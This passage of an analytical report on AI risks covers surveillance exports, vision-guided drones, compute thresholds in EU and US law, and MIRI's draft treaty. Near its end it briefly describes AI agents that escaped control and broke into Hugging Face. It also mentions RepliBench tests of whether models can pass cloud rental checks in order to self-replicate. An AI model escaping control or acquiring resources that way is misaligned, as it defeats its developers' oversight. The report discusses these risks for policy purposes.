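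Autocracies and weak democracies were also more likely to buy from China in years of unrest. A one-standard-deviation increase in unrest raised the chance of a deal that year by 7 to 10 percentage points. There was no sign of a rise in the two years before the unrest, and no similar pattern in mature democracies or in purchases from the United States.

Purchases of Chinese surveillance AI during unrest were associated with a decline in the quality of elections, but Beraja and colleagues do not claim that the technology caused it. A government that wants more control may buy cameras and weaken elections at the same time. Purchases of American surveillance AI during unrest were associated with a similar decline, though that estimate is less certain. Of the 21 autocracies and weak democracies that bought the most Chinese AI during unrest, one later became a consolidated democracy, compared with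 five of the 23 that bought less, but these numbers are too small to show much.

The deals come mostly from public announcements, and the researchers knew the value of only about 5% of them. Among those, the median deal was worth $22.5 million for China and $21.5 million for other exporters. American companies might keep quiet about sales to autocracies, but leaving those companies out of the comparison barely changed the results. In a newspaper commentary, Beraja, Yang and Yuchtman (2024) call for careful regulation because the same software has ordinary commercial uses.

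### What did American sanctions achieve?

The 2019 trade blacklist made it harder for Hikvision, SenseTime, Megvii and Yitu to buy American parts, but it did not stop them from selling. According to its annual reports, Hikvision's revenue rose from about 58 billion yuan in 2019 to 92 billion in 2024. Its profit fell from nearly 17 billion yuan in 2021 to 12 billion in 2024, though Chinese local governments were also short of money in those years.

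Later US measures restricted investment in the companies and sales of their products. The Treasury banned Americans from investing in SenseTime in December 2021, just before the company planned to sell shares in Hong Kong. SenseTime postponed the sale but raised about $740 million before the end of the month. In 2022 the US telecommunications regulator stopped approving new Hikvision equipment for sale in the United States. Hikvision lost a market, but its largest market is China.

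The blacklist did little to limit surveillance, partly because surveillance needs little compute. Chinese companies already made cameras and many of the chips inside them, and the few hundred data-centre chips that a city needs are easy to stockpile or smuggle. The sanctions could matter more for SenseTime's general-purpose models, which need far more of the chips that the United States restricts.

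The sanctions may have deterred some foreign buyers, but the export study ends in 2021, too soon to show a lasting effect. They also signalled that American companies should not help with repression in Xinjiang. There is no good evidence that they reduced surveillance there.

### Drones that recognise their targets

Many of the attack drones in Ukraine are cheap aircraft that a pilot steers using video from an on-board camera. Electronic jamming often breaks the radio link, and hills or buildings can block it when the drone descends towards its target. On-board vision software can take over for the last few hundred metres. In the simplest version, the pilot marks a target and the software follows that part of the image from frame to frame. More advanced software detects vehicles or people itself. In most systems that developers had described publicly by 2025, a person still chose the target.

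At 20 billion FLOP a frame and 30 frames a second, the detector needs 6 × 10¹¹ FLOP per second. Analysts who took apart Russian Lancet drones found Nvidia's Jetson TX2, a module from 2017 that can do about 1.3 × 10¹² FLOP per second and uses about as much power as a small light bulb. In June 2025 Ukrainian military intelligence reported a newer Jetson Orin module in another Russian drone, the V2U. Nvidia stopped selling to Russia in 2022, so the modules probably came through resellers. Because each drone carries its own chip, even a thousand drones don't need a data centre.

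Auterion, a drone software company, said in July 2025 that it would supply Ukraine with 33,000 guidance kits that use similar technology, under a Pentagon contract.

Claims about accuracy are much harder to check. Kateryna Bondar of the Center for Strategic and International Studies, a Washington think-tank, reported in March 2025 that autonomous guidance raised the share of drones that hit their targets from 10–20% to about 70–80%. At the midpoints of those ranges, an army would need between one and two drones per hit instead of nearly seven.

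A month earlier, Jack Watling and Nick Reynolds of the Royal United Services Institute in London had estimated that 60–80% of Ukraine's pilot-guided drones failed to reach their targets. Their figure covers drones in general, so it doesn't contradict Bondar's, but it is a somewhat better baseline for drones without the software. Neither estimate comes from a controlled trial. Units may give the new kits to their best pilots or use them on easier targets, and developers have a reason to publicise their best results. A hit also doesn't always destroy a vehicle.

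Some drones avoid jamming without AI by trailing a long fibre-optic cable. Watling and Reynolds attributed 60–70% of damaged and destroyed Russian equipment to small drones, but people were still flying most of these drones, so the losses are poor evidence of what vision software adds. The software could matter more if it lets one person control many drones, because armies run short of trained pilots.

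### What is known about China's military?

China has not fought a war in which outsiders could observe such weapons, so most public evidence comes from contracts, patents and displays. In a 2021 study, CSET examined 343 contracts that the Chinese military signed in 2020 for AI equipment, including autonomous vehicles and software for analysing images. Only 8% of the 273 suppliers were on American sanctions or export control lists, so blacklisting a few well-known surveillance companies does not affect most of the military's AI suppliers.

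Reuters reported in October 2025 on procurement documents and patents for robot dogs, drone swarms and other systems, some of which used DeepSeek's models. Reuters could not establish which systems worked or were in service. A patent or contract shows what the military wants, and a weapon at a parade may still be a prototype.

China's civilian drone industry is better documented. It makes most of the world's small commercial drones, and both sides in Ukraine have used Chinese drones and parts. China could therefore build large numbers of vision-guided drones even if its software were no better than anyone else's. Each drone would need chips, but these could be several generations behind an H100.

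### When vision does need a cluster

Recognising a face or following a tank does not need a large cluster, but software that has to understand what people in a video are doing might. A video-language model can answer questions put in ordinary words, such as whether somebody is handing out leaflets, without separate training for each question.

Suppose such a model has 7 billion parameters and converts each frame into 256 tokens. It needs about 3.6 × 10¹² FLOP a frame, 180 times the allowance in the city example. Analysing one frame a second from a million cameras would take about 9,000 H100s. But the city could run a small model on every frame and use the large one only for the 1% that the small model flags as unusual. The large model would then need about 90 H100s, although it would not analyse anything the small one had missed.

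Developers can also use large vision models to train small ones. Running DINOv3's full model on five small images a second from every camera would take about 43,000 H100s. Siméoni and colleagues distilled it into smaller versions, including one with roughly 300 million parameters that comes close to the original on many tasks. Running that version on the same images would take about 1,900 H100s. Meta has published the weights, so the city would pay nothing for the training.

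Training self-driving software can take far more computing power than running it. Tesla said in mid-2025 that its training cluster in Texas had the equivalent of 67,000 H100s, but the finished software runs on a computer inside each car. A fully autonomous weapon's task would be more like driving through unfamiliar streets than following a target that a pilot has marked. If weapons come to depend on this kind of ability, countries with large clusters could build better ones, and other countries might have to steal models or wait for them to be published.

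Larger models bring less benefit for face recognition. In tests by Zhu and colleagues, large networks differed much less from one another than from the small ones. The best surveillance may therefore come to need a cluster for the other tasks governments want software to do, rather than for identifying people.

### Are these harms comparable with those of AGI?

Surveillance and vision-guided weapons need only small chips, but they are already doing serious harm. A government can use cameras to find protesters or control a minority, as China has done in Xinjiang, and cheap drones have killed many soldiers and civilians in Ukraine. AI isn't responsible for all of this harm, since the same governments and armies would act without it, but it can make repression and killing cheaper.

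People fear that AGI could cause a global catastrophe in a different way. An AI that surpassed people at most intellectual work might escape control, or it might give its owner power that nobody else could resist. One laboratory could create it, and the effects could spread worldwide before other countries had time to respond. Such systems don't exist yet, and people disagree about how likely this outcome is.

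Surveillance spreads from one government to another, and each has to pay for cameras and find officials who will act on the software's output. It could still contribute to a global catastrophe if it helped authoritarian governments become permanent in most of the world. The fall in police hiring in China is an early reason to take this seriously, because rulers who need fewer people to enforce their orders have less to fear from disobedience. Drones could make wars easier to start, and a war between nuclear powers could kill on a global scale, but nuclear weapons would cause most of those deaths.

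The worst outcomes people fear from AGI are larger and harder to reverse than anything a camera network or a drone can do alone. But the harms from computer vision are much more certain, and for most of them, the people who would use the necessary computing power already have it.

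## Which threats can limits on computing power reach?

Governments regulate computing power largely because they can see it. *Computing Power and the Governance of Artificial Intelligence* (Sastry, Heim et al., 2024) lists four properties that make computing power easier to control than data, algorithms or trained models. Inspectors can detect a large training run because it needs thousands of chips and a lot of electricity. Sellers can exclude a buyer by refusing to deliver chips, whereas nobody can take back a published algorithm. Regulators can measure computing power in FLOP or in chips. Finally, few companies can make advanced chips. TSMC in Taiwan produces most of them, using machines that only the Dutch firm ASML builds.

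Most of these advantages fade as the hardware gets smaller. Training GPT-6 Astra in nine months would take 108,000 H100s. At 1,700 watts per chip, the figure Epoch AI used for Meta's Llama cluster, they would draw about 184 megawatts, as much as 150,000 American homes. A server with eight H100s draws about 14 kilowatts, which many office buildings could supply.

### The thresholds now in law

The EU's AI Act presumes that a general-purpose model poses a "systemic risk" if its training used more than 10²⁵ FLOP. The developer must then test the model, reduce serious risks and report serious incidents. *Article 51*, as published online by the European Commission, also lets the Commission designate a model below the threshold if it is equally capable, and requires the Commission to change the threshold when better algorithms or hardware make that necessary. In April, Bertuzzi (2026) reported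 in *AI model providers' outdated regulatory threshold a looming test* that experts and EU governments had urged an update, but that the Commission had not committed to one. The threshold was still 10²⁵ FLOP in late November.

California, New York and Illinois all set the threshold in their frontier AI laws at 10²⁶ FLOP. The number comes from President Biden's 2023 order on AI, according to McDermott's *Illinois advances frontier AI transparency and audit requirements*. California's law, reproduced in AGORA's *California SB 53 September 2025* (2025), requires developers above the threshold to publish a report on each new frontier model. Those with more than $500 million in annual revenue must also publish and follow a plan for managing catastrophic risks. New York rewrote its law in March 2026 to resemble California's, according to Cooley's *New York’s Frontier AI Law Gets a California Makeover*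 (2026). Illinois uses the same compute and revenue thresholds, and its *Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act* adds a yearly independent audit from 2028.

| Law | Threshold (FLOP) | In force from | Deadline for reporting a serious incident |
|---|---|---|---|
| EU | 10²⁵ | August 2025, enforceable a year later | "without undue delay" |
| California | 10²⁶ | January 2026 | 15 days |
| New York | 10²⁶ | January 2027 | 72 hours |
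| Illinois | 10²⁶ | January 2027, some duties from 2028 | 72 hours |

A cluster of 1,000 H100s running at 40% of peak speed would need almost ten months to reach the EU's threshold and eight years to reach the American threshold of 10²⁶ FLOP. A run of that size takes about 70 million H100-hours, which would cost $140 million at $2 an hour. Few companies can spend that much, so the revenue test mainly exempts laboratories that have rich investors but few customers.

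The 2023 order, since revoked, also set a lower threshold of 10²³ FLOP for biological models. None of the four laws has a separate threshold for them. The order didn't explain the figure, but the likely reason is that biological models are small. Even ESM3 and Evo 2 used too little compute to reach the general threshold, and AlphaFold used too little to reach either.

### A first filter

In *Training Compute Thresholds*, Heim and Koessler (2024) defend these thresholds as an initial filter alongside other tools. Training compute is related to a model's capabilities, and developers can estimate it before training starts. Regulators can use it to decide which models to examine more closely, then base any restrictions on those models' test results.

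Transformer's *Abandon compute thresholds at your peril* argues that the alternatives would be worse for small companies. Testing every new model for dangerous abilities would be expensive, and most tests would find nothing. User counts and measures of a model's impact are available only after release, which may be too late.

Sara Hooker, who led the AI company Cohere's research lab, is the best-known critic of fixed compute thresholds. She expects them to fail because "the relationship between compute and risk is highly uncertain and rapidly changing" (quoted in *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute*, 2026).

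Part of the problem is better software. Suppose that a danger first appears in models trained with C₀ FLOP, and that the compute needed for the same ability falls by a factor of g each year. To keep catching that danger after t years, the threshold has to be

$$C_t = \frac{C_0}{g^{\,t}}$$

If C₀ is 10²⁶ FLOP and g is 2.7, the threshold must fall to 5 × 10²⁴ FLOP after three years, which 1,000 H100s can reach in five months. If g is 6, it must fall to about 5 × 10²³ FLOP, which the same cluster can reach in two weeks. Frontier developers are also training larger models. *Trends in Frontier AI Model Count* (2025) forecasts that about 165 models will exceed 10²⁵ FLOP and 81 will exceed 10²⁶ FLOP by the end of 2028. Over time, a fixed threshold therefore covers more models but also misses more that are as capable as those it was meant to catch.

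A single compute threshold can't be both high enough to keep the number of covered models manageable and low enough to keep covering a known danger as it spreads. Transformer's article deals only with the first appearance of a danger. A threshold still works fairly well there, since new abilities usually appear first in models from companies with large clusters. It is much less useful for the models that follow. Moonshot's Kimi K2.5 matched Grok 4's general test scores but is below every threshold in the table, and Epoch AI estimates that even GPT-5 falls below the American threshold.

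Distillation gives developers another way to stay below a threshold. The first version of New York's law also covered smaller models if the developer had spent at least $5 million on distilling them from a frontier model, according to Davis Wright Tremaine's *New York Enacts RAISE Act for AI Transparency Amid Federal Preemption Debate* (2025). The definition in the amended bill, the New York State Senate's *Responsible AI Safety and Education (RAISE) Act*, has no such clause. The bill does count fine-tuning and reinforcement learning towards the 10²⁶ threshold, as California and Illinois do, so a developer can't avoid the law by moving work into later stages of training. Legislators could restore the distillation clause, though a regulator may find it hard to prove where a foreign company got its training data.

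These laws are harder to apply to inference, the computing a model does when it is used. *Beyond Training* (2026) finds that every existing threshold depends on training compute and that none creates a duty based on inference. It suggests that a model trained with 10²⁴ FLOP could match one trained with 10²⁶ by reasoning for longer or making many attempts. But MIRI estimates that making up for a hundredfold cut in training compute would take more than 600 times as much inference compute for every task. *Inference Scaling Reshapes AI Governance* (2025) adds that the gains from more inference level off, and that a GPT-4-level model probably could not make good use of 100,000 times its usual inference compute.

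A legislator could add inference to the threshold, but whether a model exceeded it would then depend on how each customer used the model. Limits on chips avoid this problem, because a company that can't get the chips can't use them for training or inference. The American rule on remote access works this way.

The criticism that compute limits miss small specialised models is the hardest to answer. A separate threshold for biology can catch the larger tools, but one H100 could supply AlphaFold's 10²⁰ FLOP in three days. A threshold low enough to catch AlphaFold would also cover a great many student projects. Fraud presents the same problem, since Puri's figures show that criminal and ordinary workloads overlap.

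### MIRI's draft treaty

The strictest detailed proposal is MIRI's *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence*. Scher, Abecassis and colleagues (2025) want to prevent AI that is much smarter than people at every intellectual task, which they think could cause human extinction. Under their draft, a coalition led by the United States and China would ban training runs above 10²⁴ FLOP. Runs between 10²² and 10²⁴ FLOP would need approval, but smaller ones would not. Nobody could use more than 10²³ FLOP to train an existing model further.

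To enforce this, the coalition would move every cluster with more computing power or memory than 16 H100s into a declared site under inspection. Sixteen H100s cost about $500,000 in 2025, so few hobbyists own that many. Running 8-bit arithmetic at half of peak speed, 16 H100s would reach 10²² FLOP in about a week but would need two years to reach 10²⁴.

The table shows how the rules would treat new training runs of the same size as some existing ones. The EU and state laws apply only to general-purpose models, so they would not cover the biological and vision models at any size.

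| Model | Training FLOP | Current thresholds | Draft treaty |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-6 Astra | nearly 10²⁷ | Above both | Ban |
| GPT-5 | 6.6 × 10²⁵ | Above the EU's only | Ban |
| Kimi K2.5 | 5.8 × 10²⁴ | Below both | Ban |
| Evo 2 (DNA) | 2.2 × 10²⁴ | Not covered | Ban, unless exempt |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 7.5 × 10²³ | Below both | Approval needed |
| DINOv3 (vision) | 10²³ | Not covered | Approval needed |
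| AlphaFold | 10²⁰ | Not covered | No limit |
| ResNet-100 (faces) | 3–6 × 10¹⁹ | Not covered | No limit |

The treaty would stop training that leads towards AGI, as well as some large biological models. It would do little about the other threats. The 250 H100s that could analyse a million city cameras would have to be in a declared site, but the draft allows people to keep running existing models, and inspectors would be looking for forbidden training. The module found in Russia's Lancet drones is so slow that about 12,000 of these modules would be needed to equal 16 H100s. A fraudster needs one chip. Someone with two servers and an open-weight model could still run 30 to 100 agents without monitoring, and Scher and colleagues accept that nobody can stop people from using weights that are already public.

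The burden on ordinary work would be heavy. Three servers with eight H100s each in one university building would count as a covered cluster. Before a run above 10²² FLOP, a research group would have to hand over its code and give supervised access to all its data. American and Chinese inspectors would both have to approve the run in writing, on site. The group could use only techniques on an approved list. Some research would be illegal at any scale, including work on more efficient training and better AI chips. Scher and colleagues would allow exemptions for medical technology and self-driving cars, and data centres could stay in private hands.

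They also admit that small clusters would be hard to find. They think sites with 100,000 chips would be easy to locate and those with 10,000 probably would be too, but they are unsure about 1,000 and expect sites with fewer than 100 to be hard to locate. A group could also split a large run between several small clusters. A later MIRI paper, *The Closing Window* (Barnett, 2026), suggests limiting the memory of unmonitored clusters or asking internet providers to look for suspicious traffic, though a skilled group might evade such checks.

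### How long would the limits hold?

Without the ban on research, efficiency gains would quickly make the limits less effective. The table uses the lowest and highest rates Barnett cites, threefold and sixtyfold a year, and two rates in between. The middle column gives the time until a run of 10²⁴ FLOP could match GPT-6 Astra, and the last gives the time until the limit of 16 H100s would have to fall to a single chip to stay equally strict.

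| Yearly fall in compute needed | 10²⁴ FLOP matches Astra | Limit falls to one H100 |
|---|---|---|
| 3-fold | 6.3 years | 2.5 years |
| 6-fold | 3.9 years | 1.5 years |
| 10-fold | 3.0 years | 1.2 years |
| 60-fold | 1.7 years | 8 months |

These times are probably too short. Gundlach and colleagues found that the most valuable improvements save much less compute in small runs, and a ban on large runs would leave researchers with fewer ways to discover new improvements. If the research ban cut progress to 1.5-fold a year, the wait in the middle column would be 17 years. But a single invention could make that forecast wrong, and a government can hide a few dozen researchers more easily than a data centre. Scher and colleagues hope that interviews and whistle-blowers would help detect hidden research, because they believe only hundreds of people are critical to frontier development.

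The draft's reason for focusing on training is also out of date. In August 2025, existing models did not obviously seem able to speed up AI research much. A year later, Anthropic rated Claude as leading 26% of its model research, though under human supervision. If today's models can find major efficiency gains by themselves, inspectors would also have to check how people use the models. Scher and colleagues say this would be harder and might become impossible.

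They concede that there is no political will for such an agreement. The proposal is most useful as an estimate of what it would take to keep a dangerous ability from appearing anywhere. That estimate includes restrictions on science as well as on chips, and even strong supporters of chip controls rarely propose restricting science.

### Surveillance and weapons

A government can ban specific kinds of surveillance regardless of how much computing power they use. The EU's AI Act bans the untargeted collection of face images from the internet or security cameras to build recognition databases. It also restricts live face recognition by police in public places, with exceptions such as searches for missing people.

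Illinois privacy law offers some evidence that such rules can change what companies do. In 2021, after a $650 million settlement over face recognition, Facebook said it would shut down its face recognition system and delete the face data of more than a billion people. Clearview AI, which built a search engine from photographs on the internet, agreed in 2022 to stop selling access to most private buyers in the United States. But when the Dutch privacy regulator fined Clearview €30.5 million in 2024, the company called the fine unenforceable because it had no office in the EU. Rules on use also depend on courts that can overrule the police, so they offer little protection to people in Xinjiang.

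Democracies can refuse to export finished systems to governments that would misuse them. The evidence that this would work is weak, because in the deals that Beraja and colleagues studied, the autocracies and weak democracies that bought during unrest turned to China. A Western ban would keep Western companies from taking part in repression and might raise the price, but buyers would still have a supplier. A ban would work better for products that China can't yet match.

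The law of war is the main tool for limiting weapons. It already forbids attacks on civilians, and many countries must review the legality of new weapons before using them. By 2025, more than ten years of United Nations talks on autonomous weapons had produced no treaty. Scher and colleagues cite the treaty on blinding lasers as a precedent for banning a weapon early. Countries adopted that ban in 1995, before any army relied on such lasers, whereas armies in Ukraine already depend on drones. Several European countries decided in 2025 to leave the treaty against landmines because they feared Russia, which suggests a ban on useful weapons may not survive a serious threat. A narrower rule, such as requiring a person to approve attacks on people, might be easier to accept, but outsiders would struggle to check it because a software update can remove the approval step.

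### Biology, fraud and propaganda

Governments can guard against biological attacks better by controlling physical materials than by limiting computing power. Companies that make DNA to order can check the customer and the sequence, but these checks are far from complete. In a test that researchers at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology published in 2024, 36 of 38 suppliers shipped disguised fragments of the 1918 influenza virus. A Microsoft-led study in *Science* in 2025 found that screening software could miss AI-designed variants of dangerous proteins. After an update, the software caught about 97% of the variants most likely to work. These results suggest that screening can improve quickly, but it needs to be mandatory, because an attacker can choose the least careful supplier.

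Fraud controls work on the payment, so it doesn't matter how well a model writes. A company can require staff to confirm a new bank account by calling a number they already have. Banks can delay unusual transfers and check that the account name matches. Decent evidence suggests that speed helps. In 2023 the FBI tried to stop about 3,000 fraudulent payments worth $758 million, and banks froze 71% of the money. That figure covers only cases that victims reported in time, which leaves out many others.

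Propaganda has no equally good point of control. Platforms can close networks of fake accounts to limit propagandists' access to the audience they need most, but nobody has shown how much this reduces propaganda's effect on opinion. Rules against false political content can also easily become censorship.

### Hacking and runaway agents

Compute thresholds can give defenders early notice of a model that is good at hacking, but the notice helps only if they install patches, which they are often slow to do. Verizon's 2025 report on data breaches found that organisations had fully patched only 54% of the known flaws it tracked in network-edge devices, such as VPN gateways, and took a median of 32 days to do so. In 2017 the WannaCry attack disrupted British hospitals two months after Microsoft had released a patch. Automatic updates would have prevented much of that damage, although hospitals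 sometimes delay updates because they can break medical equipment. Regulators could require suppliers to provide patches quickly and support old products for longer.

Duties on companies are more useful than a limit on chips for dealing with agents that escape control. The agents that broke into Hugging Face needed only a few of OpenAI's own servers, and a frontier developer would have that many under any workable limit. The state laws require the largest developers to plan for risks from models they use internally, and California's law also covers the security of unreleased weights. These laws rely on developers to notice problems and report them honestly, so Illinois's audits are a sensible addition, though nobody will know how well they work before 2028.

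Outside a developer's data centre, cloud companies can check who rents their chips. The first models in AISI's *RepliBench* tests struggled to pass such checks. Newer models may do better, but a larger training run alone does not make it easier to pass a check that involves a real person and a real bank account.
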